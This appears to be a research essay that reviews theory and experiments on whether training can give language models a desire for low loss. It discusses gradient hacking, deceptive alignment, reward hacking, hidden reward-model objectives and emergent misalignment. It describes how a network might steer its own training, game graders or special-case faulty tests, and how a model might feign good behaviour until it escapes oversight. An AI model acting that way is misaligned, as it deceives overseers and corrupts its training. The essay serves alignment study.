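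Sun and colleagues found that the less likely a keyword was in its text before training, the more it spread to other contexts afterward. Keywords with a starting probability above about one in a thousand hardly spread at all. The pattern held for each of 12 keywords separately, so it does not arise merely because some words are rarer than others. Keywords spread much less to contexts outside their own theme, such as questions about countries or jobs.

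These results support the reversed argument in one respect, since surprising targets affected far more than the passage they came from. But the model had picked up a habit of saying "vermilion" when the topic was colour, and joy doesn't explain why it would call sand vermilion. A motive would have to produce different outputs in different situations, all tending towards the same outcome. The spread was also partly separable from the learning. Two remedies tested by Sun and colleagues, one of which discards the largest parameter updates, reduced the spread by 50 to 95 percent while the models still learned the texts.

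### Steering the gradient from inside

A model that cannot choose its data might still influence how the data change it. In what researchers call gradient hacking, part of a network steers gradient descent so that training moves the whole network towards that part's own goal. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes the usual picture, which it considers confused. In this picture, the training data are fixed, so the loss depends only on the parameters. The part makes the network's outputs worse whenever its goal is not met, so gradient descent can lower the loss by moving the network towards that goal.

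Conjecture's essay explains why this is hard to do. Gradient descent updates every parameter at once, including the hidden part's own parameters and all its connections to the rest of the network, so the hidden part cannot shield itself. Each update depends only on the slope of the loss at the current point, so the hidden part also cannot protect itself by having lowered the loss earlier, promising to lower it later, or threatening to raise it. If it is set up to raise the loss when changed, training will still change it, and later updates will remove whatever made the loss go up.

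A short calculation makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose the hidden part wants to protect a parameter w, and adds to the loss a term

s × D(w)

where D is the damage it does to the network's predictions and s is the strength of the connection through which it does it. D is smooth and never negative. The slope of this term is s × D′(w) for w and D(w) for s. The hidden part can influence w only where D′(w) is not zero. But wherever D is zero it is at its minimum, so D′ is zero there too. The hidden part therefore has to do some actual damage to have any influence, and whenever it does, gradient descent reduces s.

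Conjecture's essay notes that, in practice, trainers cap very large gradients, averaging over a batch could let effects on different examples cancel out, and a hidden part might survive a whole training run in a region where the loss is very flat. According to the essay, researchers should be able to detect most of these weaknesses, though probably not cancellation within batches.

Neither side has much evidence. The essay's view is based on failed attempts to construct small examples by hand, and it acknowledges that the failure may reflect a lack of creativity. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long group discussion that produced no good example either, but also no proof that one is impossible. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation* reports that people think gradient hacking is difficult or unlikely, but that convincing experiments are lacking.

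Gradient descent follows only the local slope of the loss, which protects it from threats but also limits the reversed argument. The same property prevents ordinary training from learning the parity of 50 bits, and it could also prevent training from assembling a motive whose parts are useless on their own.

### When models write the data

A model regains some control when its own behaviour affects the dataset. For this reason, Conjecture's essay excludes from its conclusions reinforcement learning and supervised training that selects new examples based on what the model does. *A conceptual framework for exploration hacking* observes that fine-tuning a model on its own answers also gives it some influence over what it learns. Under rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for example, a model that never writes the blueberry passage will never train on it.

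An agent might use this influence knowingly. *AI can be gradient aware without doing gradient hacking* compares this to practice. People repeat an exercise because they know repetition will change them, and an AI that understood its training could likewise choose some actions for the updates they would cause. It could do this by behaving in ways that became training data, without manipulating the gradient from inside.

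Outside data can also come from a model. The mathematics solutions in Diao and colleagues' experiments came from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a much larger model than any they trained. The smaller models had no influence on these solutions, but a passage that the larger model would never write could not become one of their training targets. Model-written text published today can likewise end up in the pretraining data of later models, so a model may influence what its successors learn even though it cannot avoid anything in its own dataset.

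## Whether a training target can select a desire for low loss

A supervised target determines which token should become more likely in a given context, but not why the network should produce it. A network might favour "pond" because the passage mentions fish, because a character is walking towards water, or because it wants its loss to be small and expects "pond" to achieve that. If all three reasons lead to the same probabilities, they lead to the same loss and the same gradient on the logits. Turner made this point about reward with his example of the red object that was also the goal. Exact targets would reverse his argument only if they favoured one motive over others that fit the same tokens.

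### What the gradient would need

Suppose a network contains a faint trace of the desire for low loss. Some internal computation judges how much each token would help to keep the loss down, and adds s × m_i to the logit of token i, where m_i is the judgement and s is the strength of its connection to the output. Starting from s = 0, a small increase in s lowers the loss at the rate

average over training examples of [ m_1(y_1 − p_1) + m_2(y_2 − p_2) + … ]

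Here y − p is the supervised push from before. Training strengthens the connection only if this average is positive, which requires three things:

1. The network has an internal estimate of its loss under different outputs.
2. On some training inputs, acting on that estimate changes the output.
3. The change lowers the loss to first order, so that even a very slight dose of the motive already helps.

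Of the parts that make up a desire for low loss, an estimate of the loss may be the easiest for training to produce. When a network's probabilities match the true frequencies, its average loss equals the entropy of its own prediction, so any internal measure of uncertainty is also a rough estimate of expected loss. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identifies neurons that control how confident the output is, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These "entropy neurons" have little direct effect on any token's logit. They change the overall size of the network's final activations, and the normalisation step that follows scales all the logits down together. This shows that ordinary training produces a mechanism for regulating confidence, which is closely related to loss, although regulating confidence is not the same as representing loss.

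### Reporting a belief and wanting a low loss

It is much harder to find inputs on which the motive would change the output. Suppose a network believes that the next word is "pond" with probability 0.7 and "lake" with probability 0.3. If it reports q for "pond", its expected loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If a network believes the probabilities are 70/30, its expected cross-entropy loss is 0.611 if it reports 70/30 and 0.765 if it reports 90/10. No report does better than 70/30, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual belief. A network that wants low loss will therefore report 70/30, and so will a network that has no preference about loss and just outputs what it believes.

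The gradient disappears at the same point. Suppose the judgement favours "pond" by 1 and is neutral about "lake". With a report of 70/30, the push on "pond" is 0.3 in the 70 percent of cases where "pond" is the target and −0.7 in the rest, and 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 is zero. The same holds for every judgement that uses only information already reflected in the report, and wanting to predict well adds no information about which word comes next.

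There is a gradient if the network believes "pond" has a 70% chance and "lake" 30%, but reports 90/10. The average push on "pond" is then 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9, or −0.2, and training strengthens anything that moves probability from "pond" to "lake". A desire for low loss would do that, but so would an entropy neuron, since multiplying both logits by about 0.39 turns 90/10 into 70/30. The neuron only has to become active where the network is overconfident. The desire needs an estimate of loss, a comparison between possible outputs and a connection that acts on the result. Because these parts must develop together, the desire would grow slowly, and the neuron could remove the error first. The remaining benefit also shrinks quickly as the error is corrected. When the network reports 71/29, the excess loss is only about 0.0002.

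In the discussion of Turner's ideas about loss, Christiano described a way to predict GPT-3's behaviour without referring to motives. One assumes that the model has certain knowledge and reasoning abilities, and asks what next-token prediction would be best, on the training distribution, for something that has them. He thought this method would do extremely well in a contest to help people predict the model's outputs. If he is right, its success is very little evidence about whether a network desires low loss, because the description would fit a network with or without that desire.

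### Where a network would find its loss

David Wheaton, who has written about how goals might form in training, doubts that pretraining would make a network aim for low loss. The training code calculates the loss after the network has finished computing, and the loss is not among the network's inputs. To aim for low loss, the network would have to form a concept of a calculation that has not happened yet. Wheaton thinks a pretrained model is much more likely to acquire a goal such as predicting the next word from the previous ones, which involves only things the model receives. He does not extend this argument to reinforcement learning, where prompts contain a lot of information about the training environment.

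A commenter replied that GPT-3 probably already understands gradient descent from its training text. Wheaton agreed that the concepts would be there, but expected that a model would need further training before it used them to think about its own updates. This distinction seems fair. Representing loss in general helps a network predict text about machine learning, but that is different from representing its own loss on the sentence it is processing.

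Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* adds an argument from partial derivatives, which measure the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. Wheaton thinks strategic deception requires both long-term goals and awareness of being in training. If a model has neither property, slightly more of either one brings no benefit, so the gradient points towards neither. The desire for low loss has parts that depend on each other in much the same way. But this argument describes the same situation as the two-weight network with both weights at exactly zero, and it weakens in the same way once the model has a trace of both parts, or once one of them has developed for some other reason.

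Turner expected his maze agent to develop a detector for exits but not for the reward register, because only the exits help it choose a move. In pretraining, the register's counterpart would be the place in memory that stores the loss from the previous batch. Even if a network could read that number, the number would not help it choose between "pond" and "lake", so the average product of the number and the remaining error would be zero.

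Turner also points out that people use the word "loss" for at least four things: the physical computations that update a network, the mathematical function those computations implement, a function that "represents" a goal, and something an agent cares about making low. He would stop saying that loss functions represent goals, and he wants anyone who says an agent cares about loss to specify what it cares about. He quotes the researcher Leo Gao, who made a similar point about reward. Several different aims could pass for wanting reward. A policy might aim to change the number in a register, replace the function that computes it, make a particular transistor misfire, or be the policy that the algorithm keeps.

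A network trained on a fixed dataset cannot achieve any of these by assigning probabilities to tokens. Christiano replied to Turner that the physical implementation of a loss matters most when the loss depends on what happens after the model acts. When a model learns by imitation, he wrote, the implementation has no special significance, and gradient descent will not select policies that intervene in the world to change it.

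Suppose a model considers writing a command that would set its recorded score to a perfect value. In reinforcement learning, if the model has access to the right computer, the command runs, the recorded reward rises and the update makes the command more likely. In supervised training, nothing executes the command. The training code only compares the model's probabilities with the word in the training text. If the model moves 1 percent of every other token's probability to the command, its loss rises by 0.01. Christiano allowed that a policy might still intervene to change the learning process, and that something that simply seizes resources could persist whatever the training code does. The supervised gradient would not have selected the intervention for lowering the loss in either case.

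### Whether hard prediction requires goals

The scoring example takes the network's belief as given. A real network has to work out what to believe with limited computation, and a desire for low loss might help it use that computation well. If so, Christiano's view that lower loss is strong evidence about what training will find is a reason to expect training to select that desire. He considers it plausible that gradient descent would find a system that reasons explicitly about how to get a low loss, but equally possible that it would find one that nobody could describe as pursuing goals.

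The idea that prediction needs goals is older than large language models. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, considered the proposal that an AI built only to answer questions would need no goals. He replied that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to learn, how to process what it observes and which of the possible answers to give.

Lauro Langosco applied this to trained predictors in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022). He considers a system that gradient descent trains on fixed data, with nobody acting on its outputs. He argues that even such a system, if it is very capable, makes thousands of decisions per second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to run first and when to stop thinking. Training has shaped all these decisions to serve accurate prediction. If the system later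 becomes able to do something new, such as taking over more computing power, the natural generalisation is to use that ability for accurate prediction too. Langosco calls this a default assumption and is not sure of it.

A commenter objected that gradient descent would remove such a system before it was complete. If part of the predictor gives a worse prediction now to make later ones easier, the loss rises and the gradient weakens that part. Langosco answered that a clever enough system would behave well throughout training and so would never raise the loss. The commenter replied that a predictor that works perfectly in training but crashes as soon as it is deployed would also get a low loss, yet nobody expects training to produce one. Gradient descent also has to pass through imperfect versions, which would sometimes misjudge whether they were in training and reveal themselves.

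The commenter's argument works against a predictor that sacrifices accuracy for a later advantage, but not against one that wants a low loss on the word it is currently predicting, because that predictor would never make the sacrifice.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute a later step in Yudkowsky's argument. In their restatement, good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, those decisions must serve the goal of accuracy, and a system with that goal would see the advantage of gaining control over humanity. They reply that accuracy on the current prediction is a very short-term goal. More importantly, they argue, the part of the network that directs attention needs a model of what its choices do, and during training those choices never visibly affect anything outside the computation. A model of the computation alone explains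 everything that part of the network has experienced, so it has no reason to adopt a more complex model in which its choices affect the planet.

They consider the reply that a good predictor must know about Earth anyway, including the computer it runs on. They answer that a planner must also know what would happen if it chose otherwise, not just what the computer actually does. Connecting each possible choice to a physical event on Earth adds complexity without improving accuracy.

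Cohen and Hutter are concerned with extinction, so they can grant that the attention-directing part exists. But this concedes quite a lot on the narrower question of whether training can select a desire for low loss. A part of the network that estimates predictive accuracy and chooses computations to increase it has something close to one of the motives Turner distinguished, the wish to make predictions that match the data. Cohen and Hutter make only the other motive implausible, caring about a number stored in a machine on Earth.

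A network does not always need even the modest version to choose what to compute. In a transformer, attention mixes information from earlier positions in proportions that vary smoothly, so backpropagation can work out how each proportion affected the loss and adjust the weights that set it. The network can learn to attend very well without ever estimating its loss, because the training algorithm has already compared the effects of attending differently. Langosco's thousands of decisions could all be made this way.

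### When the model chooses its own thoughts

The situation changes if a model writes out its reasoning before it predicts. It then has to commit to one thought, and an estimate of which thought will lead to a better prediction can change what it writes. *RLP* (2025) makes this kind of reasoning part of pretraining. The model samples a short chain of thought at a position in ordinary text, then assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Its reward is the logarithm of that probability minus the logarithm of the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the next word from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

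In this case it is easy to show a first-order gain. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin either of two thoughts, and its expected loss is 0.61 after one and 0.40 after the other. If a faint connection lets an estimate of those losses influence the choice, the expected loss falls at the rate

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.61 − 0.40)² ≈ 0.011

per unit of connection strength. The difference appears twice because it determines both how far the estimate tilts the choice and how much the tilt saves. The gain is positive whenever the estimates are right and the thoughts differ in value, in contrast to the direct prediction of "pond" or "lake", where it was exactly zero.

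However, the model samples the thoughts, so the premise that training reinforces only what already happened applies to them, even though the target word comes from a dataset. Many motives other than a desire for low loss could also lead to the same thoughts. For example, a model that likes relevant facts or enjoys careful reasoning might choose them.

### Low loss as a means to another goal

A network might also pursue low loss as a means to another goal. If it has some long-term goal and understands how training works, it can protect that goal by predicting well. Researchers call this deceptive alignment when the model behaves well only until it escapes oversight. The argument is that a very wide range of long-term goals would lead to low loss in this way, whereas the only short-term goal that does so directly is minimising the loss. In an online exchange, one proponent estimated about a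 25 percent chance that this becomes a serious problem fairly soon and resists simple fixes.

The gradient does not favour these goals over plain prediction, since the outputs are the same. If the network already reports its belief, the scheming adds nothing, and the average that determines s is zero. The argument therefore requires that training reach a network with such goals more easily than a plain predictor. A participant in the same exchange gave a reason to doubt this. A plain predictor can rely on what gradient descent has built into it over all its previous examples, which will usually work better than figuring out afresh each time how to get a low loss, as a network with a distant goal must.

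Wheaton argues that the long-term goal would not arise in pretraining. A model's output for one token plays no part in computing or scoring the next, so gradient descent would not trade accuracy on one word for accuracy on another. This is true of outputs, because teacher forcing supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted, but it is not quite true of internal computations. Through attention, the loss on "pond" can strengthen a computation that took place ten words earlier, even if this makes the prediction there somewhat worse. This kind of foresight ends with the passage, however, and a goal worth protecting through training would have to extend far beyond it. Wheaton adds that a goal with a slightly longer horizon would still be too short-term to make deception worthwhile, and would meanwhile compete with accuracy.

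Cohen and Hutter argue that if a scheming part did appear, the network would also need a part that does the imitation. During training, the schemer's only useful job would be to approve that part's output every time. A constant signal could do the same job, so training would tend to replace the schemer with one and put its parameters to better use. The schemer could not prevent this, because it has in effect only one safe choice, which gives it no control over a gradient with a very large number of components. They do not regard the argument as conclusive, because it depends on the architecture and becomes more complicated when the two parts share weights.

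### Hubinger and Turner on the pressure to do well

In 2023, Turner and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued about how strongly training pushes a model to reason about training, in a discussion prompted by Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour. Hubinger compared three kinds of model. An aligned model does what its designers intend as an end in itself, and a deceptive model does well in training in order to protect a different goal. The model he called sycophantic has doing well in training as its goal, which is close to a desire for low loss. He thought the deceptive and sycophantic models would probably beat the aligned one in most cases that matter, because working out how to do well in training is hard and they reason about it directly.

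Turner found the supposed need to do well in training "kinda weird". He objected to a pattern of reasoning in which someone imagines an algorithm, such as a loose collection of heuristics for predicting text, and then describes in English a cleverer one that works out the whole situation and picks whatever minimises the loss. Since the second would have a lower loss, the person concludes that gradient descent has an incentive to produce it. Turner answered that loss does not constrain training so tightly, and offered two pieces of evidence:

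- Developers often stop training early, while the loss could still fall, to make better use of their computing budget.
- In distillation, a "student" network learns from the full probabilities of a larger "teacher" instead of from single correct answers. Turner said that a student can reach a substantially lower loss this way than by ordinary supervised training to convergence, so even convergence is not well described as minimising loss.

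He also thought that theory was far too imprecise to support the reasoning. The best result he knew of guaranteed a test error of at most 2.7 percent on a digit-recognition task where the actual error was 2 percent. He considered this a major achievement, but still no basis for confident claims about motives.

Hubinger replied that training obviously puts strong pressure on a model to do well, but none on it to be internally trying to do well. An aligned model need not think about training at all. He defended the use of loss as a simplification. In his view, gradient descent selects for some mixture of low loss and inductive bias (the tendency to find some solutions more easily than others), and one can study the mixture by holding one fixed and varying the other. Turner denied that anyone knows that gradient descent selects for such a mixture, at least in the sense the argument needs. Carlsmith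 noted that his report leaves open how tight the constraint is, a question it calls "slack", and that reasoning about training can raise the loss by using computation that would otherwise go into the task.

The evidence from distillation now looks weaker. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that distillation cannot reach a lower cross-entropy than supervised learning when both have enough data or compute. It is more efficient only while the student's training stays below a threshold that depends on the student's size. Part of the gap Turner described therefore reflects limited training. A distilled student also follows a gradient of the same form, q − p, with the teacher's probabilities as q, so its success does not show that gradients miss available improvements.

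Early stopping is better evidence for Turner, because a motive that starts very weak and grows slowly may still be negligible when developers end the run, even if it would eventually lower the loss. The parity results also support his general complaint. But none of this shows that the gradient would fail to strengthen a desire for low loss if a small amount of that desire already lowered the loss. On that question, Hubinger's distinction between doing well and trying to do well matters more than anything he and Turner disagreed about, and it favours Turner.

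### Conditions that would expose the motive

Honest reports minimise cross-entropy, so one way to make the motive matter is to use a score that rewards a different policy. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses such a score. The model reasons about the next token, then makes a single prediction, which earns a reward only if it matches the text. Suppose the model correctly believes that the next word is "pond" with 70 percent probability and another word with 30 percent. If it samples its answer in those proportions, it will be right 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but if it always answers "pond", it will be right 70 percent of the time. A model can therefore benefit from knowing how the score works, and even a small shift towards "pond" raises the expected reward. The average policy gradient on the logit for "pond" is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.58), or 0.084. But a fixed habit of choosing the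 most likely word provides the same benefit and is far simpler than a desire for a high score.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect when the targets conflict with what the model has already learned. For example, an assistant that gives correct answers might be fine-tuned on an answer key with mistakes. Where the assistant gives the key's wrong answer a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6 and the push towards that answer is 0.99. If the mistakes are all of one kind, the model can learn them as an exception. If they are varied, but predictable to someone who knows how the key was made, a general tendency to work out what the key contains will reduce the loss on all of them. Training on exact targets would then favour matching the target over being right. This is closer to a desire for low loss than anything in plain pretraining, although a model that simply imitates the key's author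 would give the same answers.

Fixed habits fail only if the scoring changes from one input to the next. Suppose half the examples reward honest probabilities and half reward the single likeliest answer, and the prompt contains enough information to tell which rule applies. The model then has to combine its belief with an estimate of how it will be scored, so all three requirements are met, and a general tendency to act on that estimate scores better than any one habit. Reinforcement learning on many tasks with different graders resembles this setup much more than pretraining on books and web pages does, and it is also where researchers have measured reward-seeking. This setup still would not distinguish a model that wants a good score from one that follows the rule it finds in the prompt. Distinguishing them would require some prompts that state the wrong rule but contain other clues to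 the real one, so that only a model that acted on the real score would do well.

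## Experiments that try to install a disposition by supervised training

Since 2025, several research groups have used supervised training to try to give language models new dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave a certain way across many situations. A motive would produce a disposition, but a collection of habits might too, so these experiments have to test models in situations the training text did not cover.

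The main tool in these experiments is synthetic document finetuning. One language model writes thousands of imitation news articles, papers and memos that take some claim for granted, and researchers then train another model further on these documents, using next-token prediction with ordinary cross-entropy loss. Most groups want to change what a model believes or does, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses such documents to measure reward-seeking.

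This method suits the dispute because documents can describe a behaviour without containing examples of it, so training pushes the model towards the words of the description rather than the behaviour itself. If supervised training can build dispositions that were absent, these documents should sometimes produce behaviour the model had no tendency towards. If training mostly strengthens existing tendencies, the documents should work when they agree with those tendencies and fail when they oppose them. Under the reversed argument, the biggest changes should occur where the model was furthest from the text.

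### Describing reward hacking without showing it

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about a fictional version of Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one set, Claude aims to maximise its reward above all else and hacks whenever it can. In the other, it aims to fulfil the user's intent and never hacks. Neither set demonstrated hacking. The first contained about 150 million tokens and the second about 92 million. Words about reward and machine learning were similarly common in both, so exposure to the vocabulary could not explain a difference between models trained on them.

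The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set and gave them tasks that invited hacking. One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone, and exaggerating its features or playing down reported problems counted as hacking. A separate model judged the answers and checked the written reasoning for signs that the trained model was trying to maximise reward. The table gives results for the largest model in an internal series (XL) and a pretrained version of Claude Haiku.

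| Percentage of responses | Before the documents | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku, hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

Two smaller models were exceptions. One did not hack more after the first set, and the other, which often went off task anyway, did not hack less after the second. But reasoning about reward increased in every model after the "always hacks" documents, and increased more in larger models.

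The last column is the most informative for the dispute about motives. After the "never hacks" documents, XL hacked less but reasoned about reward four times as often. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents claiming that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. Training therefore changed the model's reasoning about reward separately from how often it hacked, which would be hard to explain if the model had learned only a habit of cheating.

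Nobody rewarded these models for a hack or showed them one, so a lack of past hacking does not protect a model against text that describes it. It is less clear that the documents created a new disposition, because the models already hacked about 4 percent of the time and XL already reasoned about reward in one response out of 200. Training may have strengthened processing that was already present. The small effect also counts against a strong reading of the reversed argument. After three passes through 150 million tokens in which Claude always hacks, XL still hacked less than a tenth of the time.

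Pretraining is a confound here and in every experiment that follows. The models' pretraining data already described students who work out what the examiner wants, employees who game their targets and, very probably, AI systems that exploit their reward functions. The experiment's documents may only have taught the models which familiar character to imitate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) stresses that pretraining accounts for most of the data and computing power used to train a modern language model, and cites evidence that models tend to revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining.

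### From a belief about graders to an objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) started with documents that described only graders, whereas Hu and colleagues described Claude's own aims. The graders were reward models, the separate networks that score a language model's answers in imitation of human judges during reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers invented 52 errors for reward models to make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and penalising answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They wanted a model that does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows that users would not want it.

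Training had three stages, beginning with Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Next-token training on synthetic documents taught the model about all 52 errors.
2. Supervised fine-tuning used about 70,000 answers that exploited 47 of the errors. The model from the first stage had written them in response to prompts, and the researchers removed every conversation in which one of the other five errors could have applied.
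3. Reinforcement learning used a simulated reward model that really made the 47 errors and was indifferent to the other five.

After the first stage, the model exploited the errors about as often as the original Haiku did. Like Turner's trash-tidying agent, it had a belief about reward but no motive to go with it. During the second and third stages, it began to exploit the 47 errors, as expected, but it also exploited the five it had never practised. Two other splits of the errors into 47 and five gave similar results.

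A harder test used errors that were not on the list. Marks and colleagues showed the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models have an unexplained preference, for example for blocks of code. They then asked the model about a different article, on solar panels, and checked whether the answer contained a pointless block of code. To rule out general suggestibility, they compared this with articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The original Haiku and the model from the first stage showed almost no extra tendency to follow the preferences of reward models. That tendency grew throughout the later training.

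The researchers also left out stages to see what each contributed. Without the documents, the model was much less likely to exploit errors it had not practised, so its knowledge of the list helped extend the behaviour to new cases. Without supervised fine-tuning, the model could still learn the objective, but starting with fine-tuning helped because it ensured that the model tried the relevant actions during reinforcement learning, which, according to the premise about outputs, can reinforce only actions the model takes.

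The behaviours involving chocolate, doctors and the rest have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly. A network could learn 47 separate habits, but if it already has the list of these behaviours, a single tendency to do what reward models score highly would fit all 47. Similarly, someone who knows how the answer key was made can predict its varied mistakes. In such a case, exact targets favour one general tendency over many habits, and here the tendency extended to untrained cases.

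Marks and colleagues define an objective by behaviour, as consistent pursuit of something across many settings, including new ones. A motive, as defined here, must also be an internal computation, and the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers asked four teams that did not know about the hidden objective to investigate the model. One team found an internal feature that became active when the model abruptly switched to one of the strange behaviours, such as adding a film recommendation to the end of an answer. This is consistent with a shared computation, but it does not show that the feature caused the behaviour.

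This result counts against the strict premise about computations, because the original model showed almost no tendency to please reward models and the trained model showed a clear one. It fits Turner's revised position, which allows training to join a belief to an existing routine, since Haiku could already put chocolate in a recipe. The reversed argument is harder to reconcile with the first stage, which trained the model on exact targets about the errors and did not make it exploit them.

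Documents alone changed behaviour for Hu and colleagues but not for Marks and colleagues, most likely because Hu and colleagues' documents described what Claude wants, while the others described facts that matter only to a model that already cares about its score. The starting models also differed. Marks and colleagues used a version of Haiku already trained as an assistant, which may have made its behaviour harder to change.

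### New associations and old ones

A description can change what a model says about itself without changing what it later learns. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this on emergent misalignment, a known side effect of reward hacking. A model that learns to hack in reinforcement learning can become broadly misaligned, for example by cooperating with malicious users or undermining oversight. One remedy is inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but the wider misbehaviour mostly does not follow.

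Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents could replace the prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these, mixed equally with ordinary pretraining text. The training worked by every measure of belief. The model spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debates and judged its own hacks more favourably.

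Jose and Stastny then trained the model by reinforcement on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that passing them usually required a trick such as ending the program before any test could run. The model learned to hack nearly every time, and it became more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without reading the documents. On a score that averaged ten measures of misaligned behaviour, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual one gives a gap this large, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008. The documents had already raised the score on one of the ten measures before reinforcement began, but the difference remained with that measure excluded.

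The documents could still steer later learning when they linked things that the model did not already connect. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which AI systems that hack rewards also tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. Reinforcement taught a model that had not read the documents to hack, without noticeably changing its ethics. After the same reinforcement, a model that had read them gave consequence-based reasons much more often than the first model, and much more often than it had before it learned to hack, although nobody had rewarded it for those reasons. The result agrees with *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which two models with identical fine-tuning came to hold different values because they had first read different explanations of the behaviour. In one example that Jose and Stastny recount, documents tied certain cheese preferences to pro-American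 values, and training a model in one then brought out the other.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association but, at this scale, cannot override one of comparable depth. Pretraining had presumably linked reward hacking to bad behaviour long before the documents linked it to helpfulness. Jose and Stastny suspect the new text even strengthened the old link, because it discussed hacking and alignment together at such length. The pattern resembles the example of two pairs of weights that could produce the same output, where the pair with a head start ended up producing nearly all of it. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of documents differed in size and subject, and a model may find a link between hacking and ethics easier to learn for reasons other than its newness. The experiment also used only one model and one set of problems.

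A simple version of Turner's argument does not easily explain the contrast with the prompt. If reinforcement strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, a model that regards hacking as helpful should have that thought strengthened each time it hacks. The prompt evidently had some such effect, but the documents did not, even though the model would readily endorse their message when asked. The best defence is that a model can hold a belief without using it. The processing that produced the hacks may still have carried the older association, which reinforcement then strengthened. This is plausible, but it makes Turner's account harder to apply, because a model's stated beliefs are no longer a good guide to which thoughts training will reinforce.

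### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

Turner's account does better in an experiment that he helped to inspire, run by researchers he mentored. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special exception for the faulty one, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt urged it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing its solution, it hacked 28 percent of the time.

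The researchers then drew ten answers per problem, discarded every hack and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest solutions. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions with the offending prompt removed. The model hacked significantly more often than before, even though all the final answers in the training data were correct and the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. When the researchers left the prompt in place during fine-tuning, hacking fell, as one would expect.

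The written reasoning in the examples seems to have caused the increase in hacking. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered working around the incorrect expectations before deciding to write the correct logic first. The same 146 examples also raised hacking in GPT-4o. This is evidence against the explanation that the data carried a trait from GPT-4o-mini in a form no reader could detect, since that would probably work only on the same base model. Training on the examples lowered hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a great deal to begin with, but by less than training with the original prompt did.

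The average supervised push towards a behaviour is its frequency in the data minus the model's probability of producing it, and this explains most of this pattern. Suppose that, without the prompt, the model states an intention to pass the tests in 5 percent of its answers and gives an honest solution in 90 percent. In the training data, the intention appears in 32 percent of answers and an honest solution in 100 percent. If each is treated as a single choice, the push is 0.27 towards the intention and only 0.10 towards honesty. A model that is honest only 40 percent of the time gets a push of 0.60 towards honesty, and its hacking falls. The model's probabilities here are invented, but one commenter proposed much the same explanation, that the model gave honest answers a far higher probability than this sort of reasoning.

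Turner called the result "a win for the frame of 'reward reinforces previous computations'". In his view, training had reinforced right answers reached for the wrong reasons, and the reasons were what generalised. Some readers thought he was claiming too much credit, since safety researchers had already discussed models that score well for bad reasons before 2022. A reader raised a more substantial objection in the comment thread *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*. The reader thought the study tested whether the reasoning a model writes on the way to its answer affects how it generalises, while Turner's old essays are about whether the internal cause of its words, including the words of its reasoning, does.

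This objection is right. The suspicious reasoning was part of the text the model trained on, so the supervised gradient made it more likely, as it would any other target. Someone who believed hidden computations make no difference to generalisation would have predicted more of this reasoning, and probably more hacking with it. The same commenter noted that a gradient moves towards the easiest way of producing the target tokens, which may not be the computation that first produced them. When a model trains on its own answers under the original prompt, the two computations will usually be similar. Here the researchers removed the prompt that had caused the reasoning, so the model had to learn another way to produce it.

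Training on the code without the reasoning would be a better test. If hacking still increased, the code itself would have to contain some trace of the process that produced it. Several readers proposed this experiment, and most who made a prediction expected the effect to disappear or shrink.

The study fits the reversed argument rather well, because the fine-tuning pushed hardest on the text the model was least likely to write. But the model had already hacked at times, and the data came from a model of the same family, so the training only had to make an existing behaviour more common.

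### How long the effects last

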